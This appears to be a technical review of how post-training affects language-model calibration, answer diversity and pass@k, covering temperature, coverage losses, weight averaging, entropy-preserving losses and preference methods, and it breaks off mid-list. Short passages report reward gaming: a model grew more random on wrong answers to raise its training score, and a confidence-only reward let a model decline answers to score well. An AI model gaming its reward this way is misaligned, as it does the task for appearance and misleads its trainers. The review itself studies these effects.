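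*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats across all its samples. These errors were at least as frequent in larger models as in smaller ones. Four common types of error detector performed poorly on them, including some that don't rely on disagreement among samples. A probe that also used a second model improved detection. This fits the argument about independent errors, since a second model is less likely to share the first one's mistakes.

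### How often all samples agree

In Liu's tests on 200 TruthfulQA questions, all ten answers fell into one group on 28.5% of questions for the instruct version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for its base model. Other post-trained models had much smaller shares, at 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for the final Tülu 3 model. Only one family of models showed the large effect, and the results come from a preprint by a single independent researcher.

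The share also depends on how one groups the answers. The 28.5% comes from counting shared pairs of characters. When Liu grouped the same model's answers by mutual entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues did, the share was between 6% and 9%. Grouping by embedding similarity gave 79% on the full set of 790 questions. On 50 questions, raising the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens lowered the share from 32% to 8%.

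On questions where all ten answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is always zero, so it can't rank the questions and detects errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). The average token entropy of a single answer did slightly better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

Liu concludes that the uniformity of post-trained models undermines detection methods based on sampling. Other results from the same experiment suggest that this is only part of the explanation. On questions where the answers fell into several groups, semantic entropy still reached only 0.572 and token entropy 0.587. Disagreement was a poor guide to errors even when it was common, probably because TruthfulQA is built around misconceptions.

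It is also unclear whether the base model's samples would reveal more. Their average semantic entropy was 2.16 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten samples, so most questions received almost the same high score, which is about as uninformative as a score that is always zero. Liu's comparison with the base model was of the number of groups, not error detection, so it is unknown how much detection was lost.

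Some signs of error remain in a single response. On GSM8K, the instruct Qwen3-14B was right 84.4% of the time. When Liu kept only the half of its answers with the lowest token entropy, accuracy rose to 93.2%. A cruder rule based only on response length reached 96.0%, because the model tended to write more when it was wrong.

### Long texts that stay on course

Narrower sampling helps in long texts, where one odd token can spoil everything that follows. If 0.1% of a model's tokens derail its reasoning beyond recovery, only 37% of 1,000-token rationales will contain no such token. Reducing the rate to 0.01% raises this to 90%.

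*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* compares a model's entropy over its own text with its log loss, the average of −log p over text that people wrote. The two are equal in an entropy-calibrated model. Entropy calibration is different from having confidence in answers that matches accuracy, but the idea is similar because a model with too much entropy is less certain than its predictions warrant.

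For instance, suppose people continue a sentence one way 90% of the time and another way 10% of the time. A model that gives the two continuations 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits and a log loss of 0.52, so it is underconfident. Sharpening its probabilities to 99% and 1% lowers its entropy to 0.08 bits but raises its log loss to 0.68. The model now writes more predictably than people do and gives too little probability to the continuation they use 10% of the time. The paper uses log loss to measure diversity because a model can have a low loss only if it covers what people write.

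In the experiments, base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. As the models generated text, their entropy per token rose well above their log loss on human text, which stayed level or fell slightly. The proposed explanation is that a model occasionally draws a token that was rare in training, then continues from an unfamiliar context, where it is more likely to draw another rare token.

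Larger models were barely better on articles and stories. In the paper's simplified theory, the error shrinks as a power of the amount of training data, and the exponent is close to zero for data with as many rare items as ordinary text. At an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. Programming solutions have fewer rare items, and the error on them shrank faster as models got larger.

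This seems to conflict with Yang, Li and Holtzman's finding that models become more predictable as they write. But when sampling, they excluded the least likely tokens, the ones that would cause the drift.

Cutting off unlikely tokens in this way and lowering the temperature are both common remedies. Temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced the models' entropy but raised their log loss, and instruction tuning did the same. In the largest tuned models, entropy fell below the log loss, so the correction had gone too far, although the relation to size varied between model families. The results suggest that narrower models produce coherent long output but lose a measurable amount of coverage. However, they concern continuations of human text and don't measure whether rationales reach correct answers.

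The paper's proof that this drawback is avoidable in principle relies on a different way of choosing tokens. Lowering the temperature penalizes a token only for being unlikely at that step. The alternative also accounts for how uncertain the rest of the text would become if the model chose that token. An unusual but sound first step in a proof could then keep its probability, while an equally unlikely token that leads to gibberish would lose it. The proof assumes that one can train predictors of this future uncertainty, and the procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and candidate token, so nobody could run it as described.

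### What a higher temperature can restore

If post-training has made a model too narrow, the obvious remedy is to raise the temperature. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For a fixed list of options, this can exactly reverse the sharpening. In the earlier example, where training turned a 60% preference into 98%, a temperature of 10 restores the 60%.

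Raising the temperature can't change which option is most likely. If training has made a wrong answer more likely than the right one, a vote over many samples of those options will pick the wrong one at any temperature, though less unanimously as the temperature rises. A higher temperature can therefore make confidence based on agreement better calibrated without making the vote more accurate.

When a model writes free text, it chooses each token from tens of thousands, most of which would make no sense in that position. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 90%, another has 9%, and 1,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 1% equally.

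| Temperature | Common sensible token | Rarer sensible token | All nonsensical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 22% | 7% | 72% |

The odds between the two sensible tokens narrow from 10 to 1 at a temperature of 1 to about 3 to 1 at a temperature of 2. But the rarer token's probability rises by only four percentage points at 1.5, and at 2 it is lower than it was at 1, because most of the probability has gone to the nonsensical tokens.

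In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 14 language models. They call it a failure of calibration, but they use "calibration" to mean how a model divides probability between valid and invalid continuations, not whether its confidence matches its accuracy. In one test, the models produced short lists of random digits. Every list was equally valid, so the researchers could compute exactly how much probability went to valid lists and how evenly it was spread among them. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly over the valid lists but moved more of it to invalid output, and this trade-off was worse for four digits than for two.

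They also prove that the loss compounds with length, assuming that a token's probability falls by a constant factor with each step down the ranking and that valid tokens rank above invalid ones. By their formula, if at least 95% of a model's outputs are valid, each choice between two or more valid tokens cuts the effective share of valid texts the model covers by at least about 20%. After ten such choices, that share is at most 11%. Real distributions don't follow the assumed shape exactly, so the figures are illustrative.

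Dropping unlikely tokens before sampling helps if the valid tokens rank above the invalid ones. They did when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked to name a random US state, so a cutoff set to the number of valid tokens could combine full validity with full diversity at a suitable temperature. The ranking was less orderly for story openings. After the word "In", the token ranked 35,007th, "Darth", led to a good story about Darth Vader's castle, while the token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", so any rank cutoff that kept "Darth" would also keep the misspelling.

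Banayeeanzade and colleagues estimated how much diversity such cutoffs lose by using another language model to label tokens as valid or invalid. Its labels agreed with human judgments about 81% of the time. Sampling only from the valid tokens for the first two steps gave an embedding diversity of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for temperature alone. The spread around each figure was about 0.13, so the advantage over the best cutoff is uncertain. They also examined one programming problem, where correct and incorrect solutions were mixed throughout the ranking by probability. If that is typical of reasoning tasks, a higher temperature would bring back errors along with the rarer correct methods.

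Liu's results are consistent with these limits. With five samples for each of 50 questions, all five answers were counted as the same on 62% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still on 38% at a temperature of 1.5.

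## Supervised fine-tuning with confidence held down

Weakening the push toward certainty during training is a direct way to test whether overconfidence narrows a model's reasoning, which comparing finished models can't show. Several groups have done this for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting models usually solve more problems over many attempts, but they are often somewhat less accurate on a single attempt. The experiments provide much less evidence about calibration or the variety of methods the models use.

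### Longer training, fewer problems solved

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 base models on 12,000 problems from MATH and tested them on another 500. The models learned to give the answer without any reasoning. The training loss was the ordinary −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

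| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, epoch 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 8 billion parameters, epoch 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |
| 70 billion parameters, epoch 1 | 5.9 | 34.3 | 68.8 | 84.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, epoch 4 | 7.9 | 22.2 | 44.2 | 65.9 |

Three more passes through the data made both models better at a single attempt and much worse over 256.

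As in reinforcement learning, pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls because training affects problems unevenly. In Chen and colleagues' two-problem example, one model puts all its probability on a single answer to each problem, and only one of those answers is right, so its pass@k is 50% however many samples a user draws. Another model gives each right answer a probability of only 10%, but its pass@k exceeds 50% at seven samples.

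They also measured the probability of the answer a model gives when it always chooses the most likely token. This confidence rose over the four epochs, and by the end few of the highly confident answers were right.

These models write no rationales, so the experiment concerns the diversity of answers, not of reasoning. Lucky guesses also count as successes. On AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the smaller model solved 80.5% of problems within about 4,000 attempts after one epoch. Drawing 4,000 numbers at random from that range would solve about 98%. The later drop to 35.8% therefore suggests that the model was guessing from a narrower set of answers, not that it had forgotten how to solve the problems.

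The ordinary loss is not always bad for repeated sampling. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that next-token training implicitly improves coverage, which is roughly whether a model gives good responses enough probability for repeated sampling to find them. In the experiments on MATH, the harm came from training on the same problems for multiple epochs, and pass@256 was highest after the first epoch. A developer who planned to draw hundreds of samples could have stopped there, although pass@1 would have been lower than with further training.

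### The best confidence for many attempts

How confident a model should be depends on how many samples a user will draw. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the best possible model's highest confidence, given how often its first-ranked answer, second-ranked answer and so on are right. Both bounds fall as the number of samples N grows. With one sample, the lower bound is 100%, so the best model always gives its top answer. With many samples, the upper bound is low enough that the model must spread its probability over several answers.

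A case with two answers shows why. Suppose that a model can narrow every problem down to two answers, and the first is right 80% of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability q, the chance that N samples all miss the right answer is

0.8(1 − q)^N + 0.2q^N.

For N above 1, this is lowest when (q/(1 − q))^(N−1) = 4. The best confidence in the first answer is therefore 100% for one sample, 80% for two, 59% for five and 52% for sixteen. So the best model is overconfident for one sample, calibrated for two and underconfident for more than two.

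We therefore shouldn't expect training for success over many samples to produce calibrated confidence. Chen and colleagues describe their models as approximately well calibrated, but they mean only that higher-confidence answers are right at least as often as lower-confidence ones. A model can meet that condition while giving 99% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time.

### The coverage loss

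Their alternative to the ordinary loss is

−log(1 − (1 − p)^N),

the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of N samples gives the right answer. With N = 1 it is the same as the ordinary loss. For larger N, its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by

F = Np(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N).

When N = 64, F is about 0.97 at p = 0.001, 0.72 at p = 0.01, 0.13 at p = 0.05 and 0.008 at p = 0.1. Once the right answer has a probability of 10%, training on that problem almost stops, because 64 samples already have a 99.9% chance of including it. F is never negative, so the loss doesn't push confidence down. The loss is still lowest at p = 1, but training focuses mostly on problems that the model rarely solves.

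In the direct-answer experiments, Chen and colleagues also replaced any problem whose F was below 0.3 with a new one. By the formula, with N = 256 this removes a problem once its right answer reaches a probability of about 0.8%. The intervention therefore changes which problems the model trains on as well as how confident it becomes. They don't report a run with the same replacements but the ordinary loss, which would separate the two effects.

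They do have evidence that easy problems cause much of the harm. At two points in the first epoch, they calculated how a small training step on unseen problems would affect pass@256 on the test set. Early in the epoch, problems of every difficulty raised pass@256, but near the end the easiest ones lowered it. Yuan and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning on problems a model already solved also tended to lower pass@256.

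The results varied with N as the theory predicts. Models trained with a larger N were less confident after four epochs. They did worse than the ordinary model when allowed few attempts and better when allowed many. For each number of attempts, the best results came from training with N close to that number. Because the effect varied with N, these results are better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from the choice of problems.

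### The same loss with reasoning

A model that reasons can reach the same answer through many rationales, so p is the total probability of all rationales that end in the right answer. Chen and colleagues estimated p by sampling 64 rationales per problem, which took about ten times as much computation as the training step. They dropped problems that the model solved in more than 10% of its samples. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's results on MATH, in percent, with N = 64 for the coverage loss.

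| Epoch | Loss | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 4.3 | 30.2 | 51.2 |
| 1 | Coverage | 5.0 | 34.2 | 55.3 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 9.0 | 41.6 | 61.7 |
| 3 | Coverage | 8.3 | 42.6 | 63.1 |
| 5 | Ordinary | 9.9 | 40.9 | 60.9 |
| 5 | Coverage | 7.8 | 42.8 | 64.3 |

After five epochs, the model trained with the coverage loss scored 2.1 points lower on a single attempt and 3.4 points higher over 64 attempts (pass@64) than the model trained with the ordinary loss. The standard errors at pass@64 were 0.6 points, so the gain is probably real, though modest. It is useful only to someone who draws dozens of samples and has a checker that can pick out a correct one. A user who reads one answer would be better off with the ordinary loss.

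The ordinary loss also did much less harm here than in the direct-answer experiment. Pass@64 fell by less than a point between the third and fifth epochs, which is within the margin of error, and the model's confidence in its most likely answer rose only slightly. This fits the view that rising confidence causes the decline, but it also means the large drop, from 65.2% to 44.5%, applies to models that answer without reasoning.

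Chen and colleagues report no calibration error, so their experiment doesn't show that the coverage loss improves calibration. A higher pass@64 also doesn't by itself mean that the model uses more varied methods. A model that always sets up a problem the same way but makes different arithmetic slips will give varied answers, and one of 64 may well be right. To show that lower confidence preserves a variety of methods, researchers would have to count the methods among correct rationales, as Yu and colleagues did for reinforcement learning.

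### Searching for proofs

Formal proofs suit this approach because a program can check every step. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write proofs in Lean, a formal language. Applying the coverage loss to whole proofs raised the share of problems solved on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formalized mathematics problems, from 37.4% to 38.7% with about 4,000 attempts per problem.

They then applied the loss to each step separately. With N = 8 per step, training does little to raise the probability of a step above one in eight. A four-step proof then has a probability of roughly 1 in 8⁴, or 1 in 4,096, so 4,000 attempts have about a 62% chance of finding it. With N = 32, a two-step proof takes about a thousand attempts, but a four-step proof takes about a million. A large N therefore helps with short proofs that use unlikely steps, while a small N is better for long proofs.

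The best single models solved 39.5% of MiniF2F and 56.5% of 2,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library, compared with 55.6% of the library theorems for a model trained with the ordinary loss. The gains were larger when the researchers pooled attempts from five models trained with different values of N, including the ordinary one. Together these solved 62.2% of the library theorems and 43.6% of MiniF2F, while the ordinary model solved 57.0% and 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. But five ordinary models trained from different random seeds might also have beaten a single one, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from varying the confidence.

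Nobody seems to have independently replicated the coverage loss, but other researchers have confirmed the decline it is meant to prevent.

### Averaging early and late weights

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that pass@k also declined in small models that reason step by step. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased problems with worked solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier.

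To see what had changed, they drew 100 rationales from Gemma for each GSM8K test problem at several points in training and measured three kinds of diversity:

- the number of distinct final answers divided by the number of rationales,
- the number of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, divided in the same way,
- how far apart the rationales were in meaning, according to their embeddings.

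All three measures fell as training went on. Of the three, the sequence of operations comes closest to measuring the solution method, because a GSM8K solution is mostly a chain of arithmetic steps such as 5 + 3 = 8. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model converges on a single rationale for each question.

That conclusion is too strong, because the measures include wrong rationales. Some of the lost diversity may have been errors, as in Olmo 3.

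Their remedy requires no new loss. They average each weight in a late checkpoint with the corresponding weight in the checkpoint from the first epoch,

w = ½w_early + ½w_late.

Earlier researchers had used this technique, called WiSE-FT, to make fine-tuned models more robust on unfamiliar data. On GSM8K, the averaged Gemma model had higher pass@1 and pass@k than the late checkpoint, and both scores kept rising as the late checkpoint received more training. On MATH problems, it did 5–7% better than the final checkpoint when a majority vote or a reward model chose among the samples, so the benefit didn't depend on a perfect checker. Reinforcement learning that started from the averaged model also reached a higher pass@1 with less data.

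A model can therefore preserve its success rate over many attempts without losing accuracy on a single one. Raising the temperature usually lowers single-attempt accuracy. Dang and colleagues sampled the unaveraged checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6, and none reached the pass@k of the final averaged model.

They explain the difference with a bound on the average pass@k over a set of problems,

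average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2),

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the error rate between problems. SFT lowers m but raises v, because the model comes to solve some problems almost always and others almost never. A higher temperature lowers v but raises m. Averaging the weights lowered both.

For k = 2, the bound is exact. A model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@2 of 75%, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@2 of 50%. For large k, the bound is too loose to explain the decline. The second model still solves only half the problems in 32 attempts, but the bound is above 99.9%.

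A narrow model may still give the right answer a useful probability. In one test on GSM8K, two ordinary samples from a fine-tuned model included the right answer 57% of the time, while the two most probable distinct answers included it 76% of the time. Many samples are wasted repeating an answer the model has already given. However, finding the most probable answers requires estimating the whole distribution, which itself takes many samples.

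The pattern was weaker in a larger model. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 mathematics, science and coding problems with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then tested it on AIME 2024. Its answers again became less diverse, but pass@k kept rising, though more slowly. A model can lose answer diversity and still solve more problems over many attempts if it learns enough from the new data. Averaging the model's weights from the third and fifth epochs still improved both pass@1 and pass@k, although the test had only 30 problems.

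*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) proposes a more selective version, which returns only some of a post-trained model's layers to their pretrained weights. This gave larger gains than averaging all the weights, at pass@1 through pass@64. But the test used only GSM8K problems that the post-trained model fails when it always chooses the most likely token. This selection favours any altered model over the original, so the gains may not hold for GSM8K as a whole.

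### Losses that preserve entropy

Other researchers have changed the loss so that it pushes the model less toward certainty on each token. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) compares several such losses on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

They prove that one of them, GEM, is equivalent to applying the ordinary loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities. Take again a sentence that people continue one way 90% of the time and another way 10%. If GEM sharpens with a temperature of 0.5, the sharpened probabilities match the data when the model's own are 75% and 25%, so at the optimum the model is underconfident by 15 points. Ordinary training followed by sampling at a temperature of 2 would give the same probabilities. GEM can do better than ordinary training with a higher sampling temperature only because real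 training stops before it reaches the optimum.

Focal loss instead gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, much as F does for whole answers. In one common setting, a token with a probability of 90% gets about 3% of the ordinary gradient, and one with a probability of 50% gets 60%. Klypa and Cherednichenko combine the two ideas in a loss they call TOFU.

On writing tasks, these losses kept much of the variety that ordinary SFT removed. In OLMo-2-13B, ordinary SFT on the Alpaca instructions raised Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap between responses, from 13.9 to 45.0 out of 100 on short prompts. With TOFU it rose only to 21.3, and the average quality rating was 4.1 out of 5 instead of 4.3.

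On mathematics, TOFU again did better than the ordinary loss over many attempts but usually worse on a single attempt. It raised the share of problems with at least one correct sample in all nine comparisons, by an average of 3.7 points. Average single-sample accuracy fell in eight of the nine, and by 2.5 points overall. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, that share rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, while single-sample accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%.

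GEM had the opposite effect on GSM8K. It improved single-sample accuracy in all three models but lowered the share of problems solved at least once by 3.6 to 6.0 points. A loss designed to preserve diversity doesn't necessarily increase the number of problems solved over many attempts.

Extra entropy may just be noise. In *Learning While Staying Curious* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues added an entropy bonus while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 46,000 problems with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Average token entropy rose from 0.31 to 0.36 nats, but pass@32 didn't improve, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 48.1%. The bonus raises uncertainty everywhere, including at numbers and names, where usually only one token is right. Limiting the bonus to the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy raised average accuracy on three other benchmarks from 50.4% to 52.3%.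 *SED-SFT* (2026) likewise argues that preserving diversity at tokens with little real choice can reduce accuracy.

Wang and colleagues' method, CurioSFT, trains a model partly to match a slowly updated copy of itself at a higher temperature. The temperature rises most at tokens where the copy's predictions are already uncertain, such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Average accuracy rose to 51.0% and token entropy to 0.43 nats. After further training with GRPO, accuracy reached 58.7%, compared with 53.7% when starting from ordinary SFT. The gains after GRPO were smaller in Qwen3-4B (2.3 points) and Llama-3.1-8B (2.0 points).

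Token entropy alone doesn't explain these results. GEM left the model with much more entropy than CurioSFT did, at 0.66 nats, but its accuracy after GRPO was lower, at 56.2%. PSFT, which limits how far each update can move the model, reached 56.8% with an entropy of only 0.32 nats, almost the same as ordinary SFT's. Wang and colleagues say that SFT causes entropy to collapse, but they are describing a fall during the SFT run. In their figures, the base model's entropy is 0.15 nats, lower than that of every fine-tuned version.

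Training can also do the reverse and favour tokens the model already finds likely. *PriFT* (2026) reports that one such method, DFT, pushed many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tokens to nearly zero entropy. The model did well over a few attempts but gained less than others from additional ones. Weighting tokens by the pretrained model's fixed probabilities instead kept entropy higher and pass@k strong from 1 to 64 attempts. These results fit the idea that overconfidence limits the benefit of repeated sampling. But when Wang and colleagues tested DFT on the same base model, it lowered average entropy only from 0.31 to 0.29 nats, so the size of its effect seems to depend on the training data or settings.

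## Preference and reward training aimed at calibration or diversity

Preference training and reinforcement learning can target overconfidence or lost diversity directly, because developers choose what to reward. Giving entropy its own weight in preference training improved both calibration and the variety of responses, but it made single attempts at mathematics problems less accurate. The effect of calibration rewards on diversity depends on whether they train a model's stated confidence or how often it gives each answer. None of these experiments measured both the calibration of a retrained model and the variety of its rationales.

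### A separate weight for entropy

Slocum and colleagues give the two parts of the KL penalty, variety and closeness to the reference model, separate coefficients. Their method, soft preference learning, maximizes

E_π[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

H(π) is the entropy, and H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) is the cross-entropy. Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. A larger α increases the reward for variety.

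In their experiments they used a DPO version of this objective. For a response y that raters preferred to y′, the loss is

−log σ(α log[π(y)/π(y′)] − β log[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]).

In the earlier example of a 60% preference, ordinary DPO at β = 0.1 required odds of 58 to 1. Raising α to 0.2 lowers the required odds to about 8 to 1.

At the optimum, soft preference learning gives each whole response its probability under DPO raised to the power β/α, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature over whole responses, which Slocum and colleagues call a global temperature. Unlike an ordinary temperature, it accounts for what could follow each token.

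This optimum can't fully explain the results. Slocum and colleagues trained models at global temperatures of up to 11. Raising probabilities to the power 1/11 would make a one-in-a-million token more than a quarter as likely as a near-certain one. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, a model at the exact optimum would write mostly nonsense. The trained models never did, so training must have stopped far short of the optimum, which probably accounts for some of their coherence.

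### More varied responses, less accurate single attempts

For chat, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired three measures of diversity with three of quality. On all nine pairs, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO sampled at higher temperatures. When DPO also used cutoffs that drop unlikely tokens, soft preference learning still gave a better trade-off on six. More diversity eventually lowered quality under every method.

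For mathematics, a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT was trained further and then made 128 attempts at each problem. The table compares the percentage of problems solved with DPO and with soft preference learning at a global temperature of 1.1.

| Problems | One attempt, DPO | One attempt, soft | 128 attempts, DPO | 128 attempts, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 34.2 | 24.3 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
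| GSM8K, medium | 9.0 | 5.8 | 85.3 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1.4 | 1.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH, easy | 22.5 | 18.0 | 92.8 | 92.6 |
| MATH, medium | 5.4 | 3.4 | 69.1 | 62.0 |
| MATH, hard | 0.9 | 0.8 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

Soft preference learning was less accurate on a single attempt in every group. Over 128 attempts it solved more of the hard problems but no more of the others. The gain of almost ten points on the hard GSM8K group may come from only a few problems, because that group is part of a sample of 200.

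As in RLVR and SFT, the two scores can diverge because training affects problems unevenly. If the success rate per attempt on an easy problem drops from 50% to 40%, the model is still almost certain to solve it within 128 attempts. But a rise from 0.2% to 0.4% on a hard problem increases the chance of solving it within 128 attempts from 23% to 40%.

Simpler methods achieved much of the gain from soft preference learning. DPO at an ordinary sampling temperature of 1.1 solved 54.1% of the hard GSM8K problems and 30.6% of the hard MATH problems over 128 attempts. When DPO and soft preference learning both dropped unlikely tokens, DPO did better on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did better on the hard MATH problems.

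Slocum and colleagues found that soft preference learning produced 17% more distinct final solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH. They say that their models use more varied problem-solving strategies, but additional wrong answers would also raise this count, so it doesn't show that the models used more methods.

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Slocum and colleagues measured likelihood confidence on TruthfulQA and MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. DPO made calibration considerably worse than it had been after SFT. Raising the global temperature reversed this, and the models soon became better calibrated than the SFT model. Their accuracy stayed similar to DPO's and was slightly higher at global temperatures just above 1.

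Diversity and calibration improved together in this experiment, as the theory predicts when the same sharpening has reduced both. But this doesn't show that lower confidence made the responses more varied, because raising α directly affects both confidence and variety.

The calibration gain may not require retraining either. Each answer here is a single letter, so a global temperature has much the same effect as the ordinary temperature adjustment that worked for Kadavath and colleagues.

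Pan and colleagues later compared soft preference learning with standard preference training on four instruct models. Soft preference learning produced more varied responses in three of them. In the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, it scored lower than standard training on both average diversity (37.2 versus 38.0) and quality (6.7 versus 7.8 out of 10). They were testing it against their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully, but the result suggests that the right value of α varies between models.

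Pan and colleagues' own method, QEMPO, maximizes entropy while requiring the average reward to be at least as high as under RLHF. In mathematics, it solved about as many problems as RLHF when given one attempt at each, and more when given many. In early runs, the model could improve its training score by becoming more random on problems it got wrong, and its reward fell sharply. They fixed this by encouraging entropy only on correct responses.

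### A ceiling on learned preferences

Huang and colleagues target overconfidence instead of diversity. They first tried five methods that need no retraining, such as telling the model to express uncertainty or taking a vote over ten samples. None of the settings that kept at least 97% of the correct answers removed more than 8.3% of the high-confidence errors in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct.

They then changed the DPO loss so that it stops rewarding ever larger values of βΔ, where Δ is again the gap in log-probability that training opens between the preferred and rejected responses. The bounded version is

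−log σ(min(βΔ, M)), with M = 3.8 · exp(−H_ref / log V).

H_ref is the reference model's entropy and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches M, the loss stops changing, so the pair no longer affects training. M is lower when the reference model is less certain. With an entropy of 2 nats and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, M drops from 3.8 to about 3.1.

This ceiling is high, since a βΔ of 3.8 corresponds to a preference of about 98%. If 60% of raters prefer a response, the matching βΔ is only 0.41. At β = 0.1, training can still multiply the odds between two responses by more than 10¹⁶. The bound therefore keeps βΔ from growing without limit, but it doesn't make the model's confidence match the evidence in the ratings.

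The results on the Mistral-7B instruct model fit this analysis.

| | High-confidence errors, DPO | High-confidence errors, bounded | ECE, DPO | ECE, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 epoch | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| After 3 epochs | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| After 8 epochs | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| After 10 epochs | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

Huang and colleagues emphasize a 35.3% reduction, but they measured it after eight epochs, when ordinary DPO had already considerably harmed the model. After one epoch, the difference was 2.4%. Stopping ordinary DPO after one epoch would have produced about as many high-confidence errors as training the bounded model for eight, with a lower calibration error. Bounding the loss did prevent a drop in accuracy. After ten epochs, the bounded model still answered 47.6% of questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for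 ordinary DPO. Its calibration error rose while its accuracy stayed the same, so its confidence must have kept growing.

Huang and colleagues' bound limits how far training suppresses rejected responses, so it could preserve some alternatives. But they report no measure of diversity for the bounded model in their main results. They tested the model on short factual answers, always choosing the most likely token, so their results give no information about rationales.

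### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Ordinary RLVR takes no account of the confidence that a model expresses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train the model to state a confidence q along with its answer, and add a penalty based on the Brier score. If C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

C − (q − C)².

This scoring-rule reward is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². For a given p, this is highest at q = p, where it equals p². Because p² grows with p, the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right.

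This reward does nothing to preserve answer diversity. If one answer is right with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, giving the first with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, and giving the second with 40% confidence earns 0.16. Without a KL penalty, the best policy is always to give the first answer and state 60% confidence. That policy's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all its samples agree, so its agreement confidence is 100%. The reward doesn't depend on the rationale, so it neither protects nor directly penalizes different ways of reaching the answer.

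Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, retrained three instruct models with a semantic-level reward and tested them on four sets of factual questions. All three models had lower average calibration error than after ordinary RLVR. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.163 instead of 0.186. But confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, with an average AUROC of 0.702 for Llama, compared with 0.767 after ordinary RLVR. The stated confidence could also vary between samples that gave the same answer.

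These figures may be unfair to the method. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to it, and they trained the model with the method's original prompts, which include relevant paragraphs, but tested it without such paragraphs. They also used the confidence the model stated for a single answer, while for ordinary RLVR they calculated confidence from 16 samples.

If training rewards only the calibration of stated confidence, a model can score perfectly but be useless by declining to answer and stating zero confidence. Yu and colleagues also tested Rewarding Doubt, which scores only stated confidence, and their Mistral model then declined to answer 34.5% of one set of questions. The reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* favors answering, because declining earns 0 while answering with calibrated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct.

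### Rewarding agreement only when it is right

Yu and colleagues propose a reward that directly trains a model's sampled answers to agree when the model is right and differ when it is wrong, so that disagreement indicates a likely error. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in instruct models. Yu and colleagues measured averages between 0.74 and 0.79 in the instruct models they started from, so not all instruct models show this loss. Huang and colleagues studied high-confidence errors, which may explain the difference.

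The reward uses the group of attempts that GRPO already samples for each question, eight in this case:

1. A judge checks each answer against the reference answer.
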